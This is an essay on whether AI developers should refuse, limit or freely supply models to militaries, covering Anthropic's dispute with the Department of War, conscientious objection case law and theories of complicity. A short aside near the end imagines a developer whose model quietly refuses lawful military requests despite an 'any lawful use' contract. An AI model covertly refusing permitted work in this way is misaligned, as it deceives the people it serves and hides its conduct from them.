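# Refusing, Limiting or Supplying: AI Developers and Military Customers

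## Refuse, supply with limits, or supply without limits

Armed forces now buy artificial intelligence from companies that built it for civilian customers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do work that militaries have plenty of, such as summarising reports, writing software and searching more documents than any staff could read. When a defence ministry asks for such a model, the developer has to decide whether to supply it and, if so, whether to prohibit some uses.

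In the United States the matter came to a head after July 2025, when the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. (President Trump renamed the department the Department of War by executive order that year. Only Congress can change the legal name, so both names are in use.) Developers have three choices:

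- Full refusal means that a developer declines to supply a military at all, whatever the use. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, takes this position. Under Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), nobody may use the models "for any military, surveillance or law enforcement purpose".
- Conditional participation means that a developer supplies a military but forbids certain uses. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, supplied the Department of War but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.
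- Unconditional supply means that a developer supplies a military and adds no limits beyond those the law already sets. A defence official described such a deal in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026): xAI accepted the Department's standard of "all lawful" use for its Grok model.

A use limit is a supplier's rule on what customers may do with its product. The Department of War rejected Anthropic's two use limits and designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was still before the courts in October 2026, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

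### Positions between the three

Few suppliers refuse all military work or supply it without limits. A company may turn down weapons work and still sell the same army its office software, or it may forbid two uses and allow hundreds. Anthropic took roughly the second approach. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the jobs Claude already did for the Department, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. In what it allowed, Anthropic was much closer to xAI than to Black Forest Labs.

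OpenAI's written policy moved from refusal to supply with limits. Until 10 January 2024 it banned "military and warfare" uses and weapons development, though the company had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reports that OpenAI then removed the general ban but kept a rule against using the service to develop weapons or harm people. A spokesman said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

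Two years later OpenAI was bidding for a part in a Pentagon contest to build software for autonomous drones. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), it offered to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but declined to work on drone control, weapon integration or target selection. Among the leading developers, only xAI made a full bid. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. It says the agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one and sets three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Whether this is conditional participation or closer to unconditional supply depends on how much the red lines add to existing law. That is hard to judge from outside, because the government blacked out the whole section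 on system oversight before releasing the contract.

Some critics doubt that a supplier can stop partway along the scale. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept in 2024 that it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no part in weapons, since the command systems around a weapon are part of the weapon. Her argument is strong against a developer that helps to plan strikes and calls this analysis, but much weaker against one whose software fills in soldiers' travel claims.

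### How a military gets a model, and what it does with it

A military usually starts with a procurement contract. The 2025 contracts paid for prototypes of AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site had sued to obtain. The papers describe a closer relationship than a sale of software. The Department could give the companies test data and briefings on missions and threats. In return, the companies agreed to comment on the Department's AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. A later amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers with combatant commands, which direct American military operations around the world.

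Besides the contract, a developer usually has a usage policy, a set of rules for its customers in general. A large government buyer can negotiate its own terms to replace some of these rules. The Department of War wanted terms that allowed every lawful use, and its dispute with Anthropic was over whether the contract would keep two prohibitions.

AI developers often supply the military through another company. The main example is Palantir, an American firm that builds data-analysis platforms for armed forces and intelligence agencies. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform that could handle information up to the "secret" level, which by public accounts made Claude the first large language model in classified systems. A developer that supplies its model this way may not know how it is used. In January 2026 American special forces captured the Venezuelan president,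 Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with Claude's help. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* recounts that an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether the forces had used the model. The question alarmed the Pentagon, although Anthropic disputes that it was meant to signal disapproval.

The last step is to install the model on a network that the Department has approved for the data in question. The Department grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive information that is not classified, Level 6 covers information up to secret, and Level 7 covers more tightly restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). On 1 May 2026, the War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies would deploy AI on classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned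 xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

Much of the military's unclassified use of AI is routine paperwork. GenAI.mil, a portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, opened with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that staff would use ChatGPT there for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. The tools can also be more limited than the versions sold to the public. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that a job that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. Use limits matter little for this kind of work, which involves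 neither surveillance nor weapons. Axios reported in February that the "all lawful use" requirement was hardly relevant to unclassified systems.

On classified networks, analysts can use the same abilities to sort through intercepted messages and field reports, and planners can use them to compare courses of action or run simulations. Models can also help find targets. According to a March 2026 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, cited in an Associated Press story in The Commercial Dispatch, AI can cut the time a military needs to identify and strike a target, and can help organise weapons maintenance and supply lines. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that same month that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification".

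Analysis is hard to separate from targeting. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, pointed Scientific American to Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli military systems that reportedly generate long lists of targets for a human operator to approve. Because a person approves each strike, neither would count as a fully autonomous weapon on a narrow definition. Asaro worries that the military has still automated the choice of whom to attack, and that officers come to rely on the list. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not cover such a system as long as a human gave the final approval. A developer that wanted to exclude it would need a different and probably much broader rule.

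### Who objects

The engineer who builds a model, the company that sells it and the model itself can each, in some sense, turn down military work. Some engineers have done so by resigning. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, left in March 2026, citing "principle". She complained that OpenAI had announced its Pentagon agreement before defining the guardrails well enough (Michigan Public, 2026). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left the company in October over its current military contracts. Engineers can withhold their labour and try to persuade colleagues, but they seldom have any say over the terms of a contract.

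*The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), by two AI researchers in Montreal, describes this position with a term from the scholar Michael Rothberg. An "implicated subject" contributes to a harm or benefits from it without directing it. The responses they propose include refusing military funding, organising petitions and going on strike, though they note that a tenured professor can take risks that a foreign student may not be able to.

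A company has more power over the outcome, because it holds the product and signs the contract. It can also overrule its staff. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts how he fought Google's Pentagon deal from the inside and how Google signed it anyway. Amodei used the language of personal morality on Anthropic's behalf when he wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede" to the Department's demand.

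Developers train models to decline some requests, so a model may refuse what a soldier asks of it. The Intercept (2026) obtained documents in which Department officials asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Department replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision. A model's refusals raise separate questions about machine agency, but its developer trained them in and can train them out. They are one of the tools a company has for enforcing its limits. Companies and the people who work for them choose whether to refuse, limit or supply.

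### Two standards for comparing the choices

A decision has democratic legitimacy when people accountable to the public made it by a proper procedure. In most democracies, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide how the armed forces fight. The Pentagon's spokesman relied on this idea in February 2026 when he said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions (Fortune, 2026). Amodei accepted the principle, writing that the Department, "not private companies", makes military decisions.

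But the principle does not always favor the Department. Legislators and voters can hold officials to account only if they know what those officials have done. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) asked what safeguards the eight classified agreements contained and how the Department was informing Congress and the public, and The Intercept had to go to court to see the 2025 contracts.

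Safety leverage is a developer's power to make military use of AI safer by supplying, limiting or withholding its product. Some of it comes from knowledge, since the developer probably knows better than any buyer where its model fails. Some comes from access, such as the risk forecasts and joint exercises in the 2025 contracts, which a company that refuses altogether never gets. The rest comes from the buyer's need for the product, which can shrink quickly. The Department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by September 2026, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

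A developer can do well on one standard and badly on the other, because a use limit takes an option away from officials whom the public can hold to account. Anthropic justified its limit on fully autonomous weapons by saying that today's models are too unreliable to power them. If that is right, the limit protects soldiers and civilians, but the decision was made by executives whom nobody elected. A developer that supplies without limits leaves the decision to the government and can do little more than advise. A developer that refuses to supply overrides nobody, since the government can buy elsewhere, but it has no influence over how the military uses what it buys.

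Even advice can bring the two standards into conflict. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that developers' risk forecasts have had little evidence behind them and have favoured the developers' own interests. She called it a "subversion of democratic processes" for these companies to arbitrate risks that cost lives. On her view, a developer with a lot of safety leverage is a problem for legitimacy even if it means well.

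The conflict is milder for Anthropic's other limit, on surveillance. Amodei argued that American agencies may lawfully buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble these into a picture of anyone's life, which the law did not anticipate. A company that forbids this is still putting its own judgement ahead of the government's. But a surveillance programme that Congress never debated has less democratic legitimacy than a weapon that Congress knowingly funded, so a company's limit on it is easier to justify.

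## What conscientious objection is, and whether a company can be an objector

When Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Department's terms, he used the language of conscientious objectors. Conscientious objection means refusing, on moral grounds, to take part in something that others require or expect of you. Nearly all the law and philosophy on the subject deals with individuals, especially soldiers. Whether the idea also applies to companies matters because people often tolerate a conscientious objector even when they think the objector is wrong, while a supplier who simply dislikes a contract's terms can't expect the same tolerance.

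### Refusal and civil disobedience

The usual starting point is a distinction between two kinds of principled disobedience that the political philosopher John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), extracted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He defines conscientious refusal as "noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction or ...". His examples include early Christians who would not perform the rites of the pagan state, Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag, and a soldier who disobeys an order that plainly breaks the moral law of war. Civil disobedience is a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually intended to change a law or policy.

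For Rawls, a civilly disobedient protester addresses the majority and appeals to principles of justice that it already accepts. Someone who refuses may only want to keep out of a wrong, may have religious reasons that few others share, and may not expect to change anything. Rawls thought that protesters should normally try legal means first, whereas a soldier ordered to do something evil need not obey while an appeal is pending. He admitted that in practice the same act often has elements of both protest and refusal.

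Anthropic's stand is a mixture of this kind. Amodei addressed the public and appealed to "democratic values", as a civil disobedient would, but the company broke no law. It turned down a contract term. Nor was this conscientious objection under the strict definition in BYU's *Protecting conscience and conscientious objection*, which is refusing a legal requirement on grounds of conscience. The broader definition above also covers refusing what others merely expect, so it could include a supplier.

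Conscientious objection can look like other kinds of refusal, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by what would end them. Strikers withhold their labour to get something from an employer, and go back to work when they get it. Customers in a boycott stop buying until the seller changes its conduct. A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing and may keep doing the job. A firm that declines a contract because it pays badly will accept one that pays well. An objector would refuse at any price, even if sure that the refusal would change nothing. Real cases overlap. An engineer who resigns over a military contract and tells a journalist why is both objecting and applying pressure.

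### What the draft cases protect

American courts had to be precise about conscience because an objector who failed to qualify for exemption from the draft could go to prison. The draft law exempted anyone who opposed "participation in war in any form" because of "religious training and belief". Congress defined that belief as belief in a Supreme Being and excluded "essentially political, sociological, or philosophical views".

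The courts widened the definition because of two men who did not fit it well. Daniel Seeger would neither affirm nor deny that he believed in a Supreme Being, but professed a faith in goodness and virtue for their own sake. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that his sincere and meaningful belief filled the place in his life that God fills in a conventional believer's. Elliott Welsh went further and crossed the words "my religious training and" off his form. He said he had come to his views by reading history and sociology, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

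In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Welsh's conviction. Four justices read "religious" broadly, writing that purely ethical beliefs qualify for the exemption if a person holds them as strongly as others hold religious ones, even when politics is part of the reason. They excluded people whose beliefs were not deeply held and people whose objection rested "solely upon considerations of policy, pragmatism, or expediency". Justice Harlan cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had plainly limited the exemption to people who believed in God, and that this limit was unconstitutional. The broad reading of "religious" therefore had no majority in this case.

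Selective objection means objecting to particular wars, weapons or acts while accepting others. The draft law did not protect it. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against two men who objected to the war in Vietnam but not to all war, although nobody questioned their sincerity. Gillette would have fought to defend the country or in a United Nations peacekeeping operation. Negre, a devout Catholic, believed that his faith obliged him to tell just wars from unjust ones.

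Part of the reason was the statute's wording, since "war in any form" means all war. The Court also worried about fairness. An objection to one war can depend on almost anything, including a mistaken view of the facts, and draft boards would have struggled to separate conscience from ordinary disagreement. Articulate and well-advised applicants would have done best. An objection to one war is also "changeable and subject to nullification by changing events". The government hinted at a further argument, that selective exemptions undermine democratic decisions. The Court called this interest "highly problematical", because it would count against every objector, and did not rest its ruling on it.

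Rawls, writing at about the same time, thought that selective objectors were the more valuable kind. A state can easily exempt the few people who reject all war, since they hardly threaten its plans, but if enough citizens refuse to fight in one unjust war, the government may have to stop. Rawls also described a "contingent pacifism", which accepts that a just war is possible but holds that states now behave so badly that nobody should enlist. The same principle could permit enlisting if states behaved better.

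Later in 1971, in the boxer Muhammad Ali's case, *Clay v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court set out three tests for a drafted objector: opposition to war in any form, a basis in religious training and belief, and sincerity. Anthropic would fail the first test because it willingly supplied the military and objects to certain uses, whichever war they occur in. That puts it closer to Rawls's soldier who will fight but will not carry out a certain order.

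The precedent nearest to a supplier's position is *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), which did not involve the draft. As May (2026) recounts in *Conscientious Objection and Anthropic*, a Jehovah's Witness left a factory job after his employer assigned him to make tank turrets, and then claimed unemployment pay. Not all Witnesses condemned such work, but the Supreme Court still treated his objection as religious and ruled in his favour. No law had obliged Thomas to make turrets or stay in the job. He was contesting the state's refusal to pay him a benefit that other unemployed workers could claim.

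### What an objector gives in return

Conscientious objectors have seldom been exempted without conditions. Colonial and early state laws often made religious objectors pay for a substitute, and federal draft laws since the Civil War have required some other form of service. During the Vietnam War, this meant non-combat duty, for example as a medic, or two years of civilian work in the national interest, often in a hospital. Alternative service makes objectors share the burden instead of leaving it to whoever the draft board calls next. It also helps show who is sincere, since two years of low-paid work deters many people who only want to avoid combat. Rawls made a similar point about civil disobedience: protesters "must pay a certain price" to convince others that they are in earnest.

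Anthropic's most obvious loss was its contract. The company also offered something that looks like alternative service. According to Anthropic, it proposed joint research with the Department to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and it promised to help any replacement supplier take over without disrupting operations. The Department did not take up the research offer. The offer is rather strange as alternative service because the research was meant to improve the kind of weapon in question, which suggests that Anthropic was not objecting to autonomous weapons as such.

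The comparison with an individual objector fails on fairness. A draft board that excuses one man sends another, possibly against his will, whereas OpenAI or xAI wants the business Anthropic gives up, so Anthropic owes them nothing. Losing the contract can still be evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. The supply chain risk designation goes well beyond what a test of sincerity would require, although the Department presents it as a security measure and the two sides have fought in court over whether it was a punishment.

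### The case for a corporate conscience

Isaac Barnes May, a fellow at Yale Law School who has written a history of Quaker resistance to war, argues that Anthropic is a selective conscientious objector and that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act could protect it. That 1993 law forbids the federal government to burden religious exercise substantially unless it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means. May's argument has four premises:

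1. A business can exercise religion. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make a chain of craft stores provide health insurance covering contraceptives to which its owners had religious objections.
2. In law, religion includes ethical conviction without a God, as *Seeger* and *Welsh* showed. May thinks Anthropic is perhaps the most religious-seeming of the large AI companies. He points to its ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and to the long "constitution" it wrote to guide Claude's values.
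3. Anthropic is sincere. Its chief executive appealed to conscience, and May sees little reason to doubt the company's concern about killing civilians.
4. It does not matter that the objection is selective. *Gillette* interpreted a draft statute, whereas the 1993 law protects any sincere religious objection, and since *Thomas* the courts have not required objectors to be consistent.

If all four hold, the government would have to justify its treatment of Anthropic under the strictest test that American courts apply.

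The fourth premise seems sound, and the third is at least plausible. The first is weaker than it looks. The Court limited *Hobby Lobby* to closely held companies, and one family with a shared faith owned the stores. Anthropic has raised money from many outside investors, who share no creed.

The second premise is the weakest. *Seeger* and *Welsh* interpreted one statute, and the Court later sounded less generous. Koppelman's *Conscience, Volitional Necessity, and Religious Exemptions* (2009) cites *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the Court exempted Amish parents from a school attendance law but called Thoreau's retreat to Walden Pond "philosophical and personal rather than religious". Anthropic's objection sounds much closer to Thoreau's than to the Amish parents'.

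Claude's constitution does not help much either. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) notes that Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Anthropic enforced its two limits through a contract. The constitution is hard to treat as the company's religious doctrine on war when it may not apply to the models the company supplies to the military.

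May himself expects Anthropic not to make the argument, since calling itself religious might make the company seem odd or even cult-like to the public. In court, Anthropic has relied on free speech.

In a court brief filed in March 2026, fourteen scholars argued from Catholic teaching that Anthropic's two limits are morally right, whoever sets them (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They did not argue that Anthropic has a religion.

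Their argument about weapons begins with the Catholic rules for conduct in war, which require force to be proportionate to a legitimate military goal and to spare non-combatants. A human being has to judge both in each case, because these judgments call for practical wisdom and not "mere pattern matching". Fully autonomous weapons therefore cannot meet the conditions, however well they work.

The scholars argue that mass surveillance violates human dignity, because private communication serves human relationships and a government that collects it in bulk treats people as sources of data. They add that it violates subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest competent body should make a decision, because it moves power to a remote central authority. They conclude that Anthropic acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen". Payne (2026) reports in *Teólogos católicos pedem limites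 para uso de inteligência artificial na guerra* that they made the case again in October, in support of Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court.

The brief is good evidence that a person with a religious conscience could draw the same two lines, but it does little to show that Anthropic drew them for reasons of conscience, because the scholars attribute both lines to the company's "technical judgment" about current AI.

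### Why a company may not qualify

One objection is that a company has no single conscience. The justices in *Welsh* described objectors as people whose consciences "would give them no rest or peace" if they joined in a war. A company cannot feel that distress, and the people in it disagree. Google's managers signed a military deal over the protests of some of its researchers, and a company that limits military use can also override employees who would be glad to do the work.

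Companies, like people, make promises and break them, and we hold them responsible because their officers decide by a known procedure and bind the whole firm. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. It is therefore reasonable to call a company's commitments moral, but the conscience involved still seems to belong to the people who run it. Amodei could satisfy his own conscience by resigning. He needs a further argument to justify withholding a product that thousands of other people helped build, probably one about complicity, or whether a supplier shares the blame for what its customer does. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting harder than any other large AI company, but still thinks the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

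Profit makes sincerity harder to judge. Seeger and Welsh were ready to go to jail, which few people would do for show. A company's refusal costs it revenue but may attract customers and recruits who admire it, so outsiders can't easily tell why it refused. Abiri doubts that voluntary principles last once they become inconvenient. His example is OpenAI, which announced personalised ads in January 2026 after its chief executive had called advertising a last resort. Anthropic has done better so far, keeping its limits after the Department threatened to drop it and label it a security risk. But under *Welsh*, a mixed motive does not disqualify an objector, and an objection fails only if it rests entirely on expediency.

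The most serious objection is that vendors are not drafted. Welsh faced prison if he refused, while a company that dislikes a contract can decline to sign it. Amodei accepted this when he called the choice of contractors the Department's "prerogative". If Anthropic was always free to walk away, it is unclear what it needed an exemption from.

According to Anthropic, Department officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force the company to remove its safeguards. If they had done so and Anthropic had still refused, it would have met Rawls's definition exactly, because it would have been defying a direct administrative order. Instead, the Department designated the company a supply chain risk, which left it in roughly the position of Thomas, free to refuse but penalised for doing so.

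If the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, the company would have had a stronger claim to be called a conscientious objector but a weaker case for disobeying. *Against Freedom of Conscience* (Arneson 2010) argues that in a tolerably just democracy, people who obey laws they dislike have a right to expect the same from everyone else who benefits. On this view, citizens have a moral duty to follow even a law that offends their conscience, up to a point (Arneson excludes an order to kill an innocent person for no good reason). This is a strong argument against a company that defies the Act, but it doesn't apply to one that turns down a contract, because no law required it to sign.

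Koppelman doubts that conscience should carry much weight. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of "volitional necessity", which means being unable to act against something one cares about deeply. People can be bound in this way to causes that deserve no respect, including vile ones, so conscience is "a poor basis for claims upon other people". If Koppelman is right, nobody should defer to Anthropic just because its leaders feel strongly, and the quality of their reasons matters much more. Those reasons differ between the two limits.

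### Conscience or engineering judgement?

The limit on mass domestic surveillance fits the idea of conscience fairly well. Amodei called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He feared that AI would do it too well, not that Claude would do it badly. Better technology therefore makes his objection stronger, and no test result could answer it. The theologians describe both limits as technical judgements, which is wrong for this one.

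The objection is still narrow for one based on principle. It protects Americans, and Anthropic says it supports lawful foreign intelligence work. If the principle were human dignity, as it is for the theologians, it would seem to protect foreigners too. Amodei's wording points to a different principle, that a government must not gain this kind of power over the citizens who are supposed to control it. That would explain why the objection covers only Americans, though it will not satisfy foreigners whose messages Claude reads.

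The limit on fully autonomous weapons is harder to classify. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. This reads more like an engineer's judgment than a pacifist's. If Anthropic objects only because the product would not work, its objection seems to rest on policy and pragmatism, which *Welsh* excluded as grounds for conscientious objection.

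May still thinks the limit is ethical. He cites John Ford, a Jesuit theologian who in 1944 accepted precision bombing but condemned the obliteration of whole cities as an attack on the innocent. Ford's verdict was plainly moral, even though it depended on what bombers did in practice. Rawls's contingent pacifist reasons the same way. In each case a moral rule combines with a claim about the facts, and the conclusion changes if the facts do. Amodei's rule is that Anthropic "will not knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk".

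If the Department had answered, "We have read your warnings, and we accept the risk," an engineer giving technical advice could have handed over the software, having done the job properly. Anthropic would still have refused, because a buyer cannot accept a risk on behalf of the civilians who would bear it. That part of its position is a matter of conscience. Its claim that the models are unreliable is an engineering claim, and Anthropic cannot ask anyone to respect it simply because its leaders hold it sincerely. The Department could test the models itself, and if it found that they made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do, most of Anthropic's objection would no longer apply.

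Amodei did give one objection that better accuracy might not answer. He wrote that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day. But he added that they need guardrails which "don't exist today", so Anthropic expects somebody to meet this objection too. The theologians who came to court to defend Anthropic oppose these weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable", so on this limit they are conscientious objectors in a fuller sense than the company is.

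## Complicity, and the reply that someone else will supply it

Amodei's rule against knowingly supplying a product that endangers soldiers and civilians assumes that a supplier can be complicit in its customer's actions, meaning that it shares moral responsibility for them. Suppliers accused of complicity often reply that another company would have sold the same thing.

Nobody can be complicit in an act that isn't wrong, so a developer isn't complicit when it helps an army defend its country by fair means. People who think most American military operations are of this kind will worry less about complicity than critics of the war in Iran will. Complicity becomes a concern when some of the uses are wrong, or when the supplier can't tell whether they are.

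### What makes a supplier complicit

The fullest account of complicity is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin. The book is partly about aid agencies that have to deal with warlords to feed people. In their 2017 summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to somebody else's wrong. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it.

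Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* applies this distinction to technology. A researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses of it. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. A developer that sells access to a language model is normally a contributor at most, but its engineers would be much closer to co-principals if they tuned the model for an operation they knew to be unlawful.

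Lepora and Goodin make a contributor's blame depend on four factors, which Reagle writes as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

- Badness is how wrong the main act is.
- Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, that it was contributing and that the act was wrong.
- Contribution covers how essential the help was, how close it came to the act in the chain of causes, and whether the contributor could have reversed it.
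- Shared purpose is how far the contributor wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

Nobody can put real numbers on these terms, but the form of the equation matters. Responsibility multiplies every other term, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but bears no blame. Anthropic could have made a similar argument if the government had used the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its safeguards. Shared purpose is a separate term, so a supplier can be to blame for a wrong it deplores.

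A contribution is essential if the wrong could not realistically have happened without it. It is potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it in some circumstances but not others, as with a backup assassin who would have fired if the first had missed. A supplier with eager rivals is seldom essential. On this account, being replaceable reduces its blame but does not remove it.

In *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz argues that being replaceable doesn't reduce a person's accountability at all. His main example, as described in Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew took part, and one bomber fewer would have left the death toll the same, so every airman could truthfully say that he had made no difference. Kutz still holds each of them accountable, because he thinks people are accountable for the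 wrongs they intentionally take part in, whether or not they make a difference. Levine adds that this accountability need not mean a charge of homicide, and may instead call for regret, self-scrutiny and remembering.

Kutz disagrees with Lepora and Goodin about which suppliers are complicit. Lepora and Goodin hold that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough, even if the contributor never joins the wrongdoer in anything. Kutz's principle requires participation, and it is unclear whether a firm that sells an army the same chatbot it sells to everyone has participated in a war. A developer that attends the Department's exercises and sends staff to its commands has more plausibly participated, even if its model never changed the outcome of a strike.

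The legal philosopher John Gardner took the opposite view from Kutz. Sluiter and Yau explain in *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes* that he thought accomplices should be liable only if their help added to the amount of wrongdoing in the world. If Gardner is right, a supplier whose rival would have done exactly the same has a complete defence.

Courts have mostly been less receptive to the reply that someone else would have supplied the goods. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces used on Kurdish and Iranian villages in 1987 and 1988. Dutch law required only that his help made the crimes easier, not that it was indispensable. The courts sentenced him to sixteen and a half years for aiding war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors couldn't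 prove that he knew of the genocidal intent.

The appeal court also noted that other suppliers had stopped in 1984, while van Anraat continued until 1988. Their refusal made him harder to replace. Similarly, each AI developer that drops out could make the remaining ones more essential and weaken their claim that someone else would have supplied the military.

Closeness to the act is one of Lepora and Goodin's measures of contribution, and American courts rely on it heavily, for example when turning away taxpayers who objected to paying for wars. Sepinwall (2015), in *Conscience and Complicity*, argues that closeness is a poor guide because it tracks how implicated people feel rather than how complicit they are. If that feeling is what counts, she says, courts should normally accept a sincere objector's word, unless it rests on a factual mistake, and then ask what burden an exemption would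 place on other people.

Sepinwall is writing about when the law should excuse someone, not about who is to blame. Still, her argument should trouble a developer that takes comfort in only summarising reports for the officers who choose targets. Her argument also implies that replaceability strengthens the case for excusing the objector, because refusing does little harm to third parties if a rival can easily step in.

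### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known discussion of replaceability in moral philosophy is an example Bernard Williams uses against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results. *Against Utilitarianism* describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older man points out that the work will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary with no scruples who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

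A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams doubts that this can be right. He thinks people have a special responsibility for their own actions, which utilitarianism leaves out. He also thinks a person's integrity depends on acting from his own convictions, whereas the utilitarian treats George's conviction as one more consideration, which someone else's enthusiasm for making the weapons can outweigh.

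The utilitarian can answer that George is being squeamish. If taking the job really has the best results, his distress at taking it is a mistake, and in any case one man's distress matters less than the lives his rival's faster research would endanger.

Jonathan Glover gave a more careful version of this answer. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, starts by conceding how much the excuse would allow. Somebody is always willing to become a hired killer, or a torturer for the South African police. But he thinks that the excuse usually fails on the facts, because refusing has side effects that the chemist has left out. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, and may make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and plans to work slowly, he has to deceive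 his employer every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine a habit like that to one part of their lives. (A developer that signed an "any lawful use" clause while training its model to refuse quietly would have the same problem.)

Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice influences the next person's. For example, voters abandon a party that looks likely to lose, which makes its chances look even worse. Developers could spiral in either direction, since one public refusal makes the next easier, while a deal without limits makes it harder for other developers to ask for them.

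These effects are not always decisive. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, and accepts that he may do better to take the job. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Williams thought George's choice was too private to set a precedent. Anthropic's refusal was national news, so its position is much closer to Russell's than to George's.

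Glover considers whether refusing is right when it leaves the world worse off. He discusses the rule from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover admires people who live by this rule, but thinks it is wrong when others suffer so that they can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. He suggests that we confuse judging a person's character with judging the act.

 

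Glover's objection is stronger against companies than against George, because a company has no conscience. Integrity can therefore justify an engineer's resignation more easily than a firm's refusal to sell. The firm has to defend its refusal largely by the results of refusing, or by what it owes to the people its product might hurt.

### Calculating the difference

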